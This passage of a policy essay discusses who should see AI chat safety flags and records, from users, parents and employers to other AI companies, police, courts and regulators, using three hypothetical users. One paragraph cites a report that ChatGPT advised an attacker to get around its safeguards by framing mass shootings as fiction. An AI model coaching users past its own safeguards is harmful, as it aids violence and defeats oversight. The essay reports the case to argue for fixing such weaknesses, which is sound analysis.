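The main objection to telling users is that it teaches some of them to avoid detection. A person who learns exactly which sentence triggered a flag can reword it, and this would help someone already trying hundreds of variations. But the provider can keep the exact triggers secret, as the retailer Boozt does. A notice such as "We recorded a threat against a named person on 3 May" gives the user enough information to appeal without revealing how to write a threat that the software would miss.

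In February 2025, the Court of Justice suggested a way to settle such conflicts. An Austrian woman couldn't get a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because of a company's automated credit rating. The Court ruled that the company had to explain how it had used her data to produce the rating, but didn't have to disclose the full algorithm. If the company thought an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to show the information to a regulator or court, which would decide how much she could see. An AI company that feared evasion could likewise let a regulator decide how much of the retained record a user could see.

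Keeping flags secret also protects less than it seems to. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) cites a September 2026 Mother Jones report that ChatGPT itself had advised the attacker to get around its safeguards by describing mass shootings as fictional or hypothetical. A provider would do better to fix a weakness like that than to hide the novelist's flag from her.

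If the provider delays telling the man in order to protect his target, it should set a date to reconsider the delay. Otherwise, it could keep him uninformed indefinitely.

### Parents, chosen contacts and employers

A parent can do things no AI company can, such as sitting with a teenager through the night or locking up the medicine. But a conversation about suicide may also contain things the teenager has kept from the parent, perhaps a sexual relationship or violence at home. The parent usually needs only an alert that the teenager may be in danger and advice on how to respond, not the transcript. If the conversation suggests the parent is the danger, a reviewer should find someone else to contact.

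Adults could choose a contact in advance. The woman might name her sister, and the provider would alert her sister if a new conversation suggested immediate danger. Her sister only needs to know about the current crisis, so she has no reason to read the old record. The woman should also be able to remove her sister as a contact if they fall out.

Employers can be much more dangerous readers. Under Private Safety Processing, the employer, as the customer, receives the full alert, and under Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards it receives the flags. This protects the company's secrets, but an employee may be more afraid of her manager than of a reviewer she will never meet. If she writes about suicide on a work account, the alert could affect her next promotion.

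Employers should send alerts about attacks on their systems to the security team and keep alerts about an employee's health away from managers. An occupational health nurse might be suitable to receive the health alerts if employees know about the arrangement before they use the assistant. The provider could help by sorting alerts into categories and requiring the employer to choose a recipient for each.

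### Other AI companies

A banned user can switch to another company's assistant, and that company won't know about the ban unless someone tells it. ConductAtlas' *Government Authority Data Disclosure* quotes a clause in OpenAI's privacy policy that permits OpenAI to share personal data, including information about how people use its services, with "industry peers" in compliance with the law.

In the earlier example, 16 dangerous users deleted their data and moved to another assistant or to their own model. Suppose half of them chose another company's assistant, and that company could recognise one in four of these users from a shared record. Sharing would then identify two more dangerous users.

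Sharing whole ban lists would do a lot of harm. Anthropic's list includes people banned just for using Claude from an unsupported country, so if other companies imported it, they could lock out large numbers of people without any evidence that they are dangerous.

A safer system would borrow from Cifas. A company could share a ban only after a reviewer had confirmed a serious threat, and would send a protected form of the phone number, a reason and an expiry date, without needing to share the conversation. The recipient couldn't reject someone solely because of a match, and would need to be told about successful appeals. Article 19 of the GDPR already requires a company that erases or corrects someone's data to tell everyone it gave the data to, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

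### Police

Police can demand a user's data, or the provider can volunteer it. OpenAI's policy for government requests, in force since January 2026, allows disclosure only in response to valid legal process or in emergencies where someone could die or be seriously injured.

The table shows how many requests each company received. The numbers in brackets are requests that led the company to disclose data.

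| Company and period | Account details | Content | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 (43) | 13 (10) | 1 (1) |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 (146) | 75 (62) | 10 (1) |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 (7) | 2 (2) | 0 |

The oldest figures come from OpenAI's report for late 2024, and the newest from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, which doesn't state how many of the 2026 requests led to disclosure. Police can often obtain account details, which include names, email addresses and payment information, with a subpoena. They typically need a search warrant for content, which means what users typed or received. The table leaves out US national security requests because companies can publish the number of these only in broad ranges. OpenAI received between 0 and 249 in the second half of 2025.

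There were about 11 times as many requests for content in early 2026 as in late 2024. OpenAI disclosed data in one of ten emergency requests in late 2025. This suggests that police can't get someone's data just by calling a case urgent, though OpenAI may have had no relevant data for some of those requests.

Rijo reports that OpenAI made more than 200 voluntary referrals in the third quarter of 2026. It received an average of 73 demands for content per quarter in the first half of the year, so it may now report users to the police more often than the police demand users' conversations. OpenAI didn't say in its announcement how many of the referrals concerned violence. The referrals are separate from the 126,597 legally required reports it sent to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the first half of 2026.

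To get a search warrant, the police must explain to a judge whom they suspect and why, and the judge must approve it. When a provider refers a user to the police, its own software flags the user and its own staff decide to make the referral, so the first outsider to question that decision may be the officer who visits the user.

One referral in Florida seems to have protected someone. In March 2026, a 25-year-old man told ChatGPT about a breakup, and his messages to it soon included threats to rape and murder his ex-girlfriend. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026). In May, federal agents gave two months of his chats to the local sheriff's office, whose officers checked on the woman. She had saved screenshots of his harassment, so the police didn't have to rely on the chats alone. They arrested him that month. In August, he pleaded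 guilty to three charges, including aggravated stalking, and received eight years' probation without a felony conviction.

The file the officers received contained only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. This may not have mattered in his case, but it could be disastrous for the novelist, because "Where would he hide the body?" looks much worse without the reply that discusses her detective. A provider that refers someone to the police should include enough of both sides to show what the user meant, and leave out unrelated conversations.

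Police can also stop a company from erasing data while they apply for a warrant. In the US, they can ask it to preserve an account's data for 90 days. Anthropic received seven preservation requests covering 29 accounts in the second half of 2025. Police therefore don't need the company to keep everyone's chats in case an investigation starts later, although a request can't recover data already erased.

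Anthropic promises to tell users about government requests for their data unless it believes the law forbids this or there is an emergency. The promise doesn't cover voluntary referrals, because they aren't responses to a request. A provider could also promise to tell users about referrals once doing so no longer endangers anyone.

Once the police have a copy, the provider's expiry date does not apply to it. If the provider later clears the man, it should tell the police so they can correct their own file.

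### Courts

A court can make a record public. On 3 December 2026, Jacqueline Scott Corley, a federal judge in California, ordered the release of the Tumbler Ridge attacker's conversations with ChatGPT, which were evidence in the lawsuits against OpenAI. The release was due on 8 December.

OpenAI had asked to keep all the logs sealed, but Corley ruled that its reasons weren't specific and compelling enough to outweigh the public's general right to see court documents. She allowed only narrow redactions, such as of advice on making explosives and other weapons. The plaintiffs had also asked her to hide possible sexual content involving a minor. She refused because a central issue in the case was how ChatGPT responded to someone who identified herself as a minor with mental health problems.

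OpenAI also cited the US Stored Communications Act, which prohibits companies it covers from disclosing users' electronic communications. Corley found that OpenAI hadn't shown that the Act applied to ChatGPT. If other judges agree, private litigants may find it easier to obtain chats than emails, because US courts have generally refused to let them subpoena the content of emails from a provider.

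This case was unusual because the user was dead, the media had already published much of what she wrote, and nobody in British Columbia had claimed a privacy interest. A judge might well protect the woman who wrote about suicide if her husband's lawyer asked for her chats in a divorce, but she would have to learn about the request in time to object. OpenAI (2026) promises to notify users before it discloses their data in a civil case, where this is legally possible and appropriate.

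### Regulators

Regulators can find out whether a provider follows its own rules, which users and reporters usually can't. They could compare the access log with the reasons reviewers gave, check whether old flags had expired, and examine a sample of referrals. They can do most of this with pseudonymised records. But they might collect more conversations than they need and create another copy that someone could steal.

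OpenAI is resisting one such demand in British Columbia. After reports linked ChatGPT to the Tumbler Ridge attack, the province's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI about its policies and practices and about its chatbot's interactions with the attacker. OpenAI didn't comply. The commissioner opened an investigation in June 2026 and in September ordered the company to provide the information, according to La Presse Canadienne's *OpenAI conteste une décision concernant la tuerie de Tumbler Ridge* (2026). On 27 October, the commissioner's office announced that OpenAI had asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order.

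The investigation concerns how ChatGPT uses personal information in its replies and whether that use is appropriate, including whether the replies could influence someone's behaviour. The result could affect safety summaries, since they also use what a person wrote earlier to change later answers. OpenAI hadn't publicly explained its objection when La Presse Canadienne reported on the case, but it may have good legal reasons, such as the order's scope or the commissioner's powers.

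Still, OpenAI's position is awkward. In California, it cited British Columbia's privacy law as a reason to keep the attacker's conversations from the public, while in British Columbia it was challenging an order from the regulator that enforces that law. A regulator can examine sensitive chats without publishing them, so privacy is a weaker reason to withhold them from the regulator than from the public.

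In June 2026, several US states subpoenaed OpenAI about the safety of its users, according to ABC News' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm as IPO looms* (2026). Regulators will find it hard to judge whether safety records should be exempt from deletion if companies won't show how they use the records they already have.

### The three users' files

The software that checks new accounts should be able to read the protected form of the banned man's phone number, but none of his messages. A reviewer should read the relevant conversation to confirm the violation, and a different reviewer should read it if the man appeals. He should be able to see the ban record and its expiry date. If reviewers consider the threat credible, the police should get the messages about the attack and the replies to them, but not what he wrote about his marriage. Another AI company might receive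 the protected number and the reason for the ban under rules like those of Cifas. The provider should not share anything with his employer.

One reviewer should read the novelist's murder scene once, then clear and delete the flag. If she agrees to a note saying that she writes crime fiction, both the assistant and the monitor could use it. The police and other AI companies don't need to know anything in her file.

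Nobody should read the file of the woman who wrote about suicide unless she has agreed to keep it. If she has, separate safety software could consult it when a new conversation raises a serious concern, and she should be able to read and correct it. If she appears to be in immediate danger, her sister or an emergency service should learn where she is and that she needs help, but they can help her without reading what she wrote a year ago.
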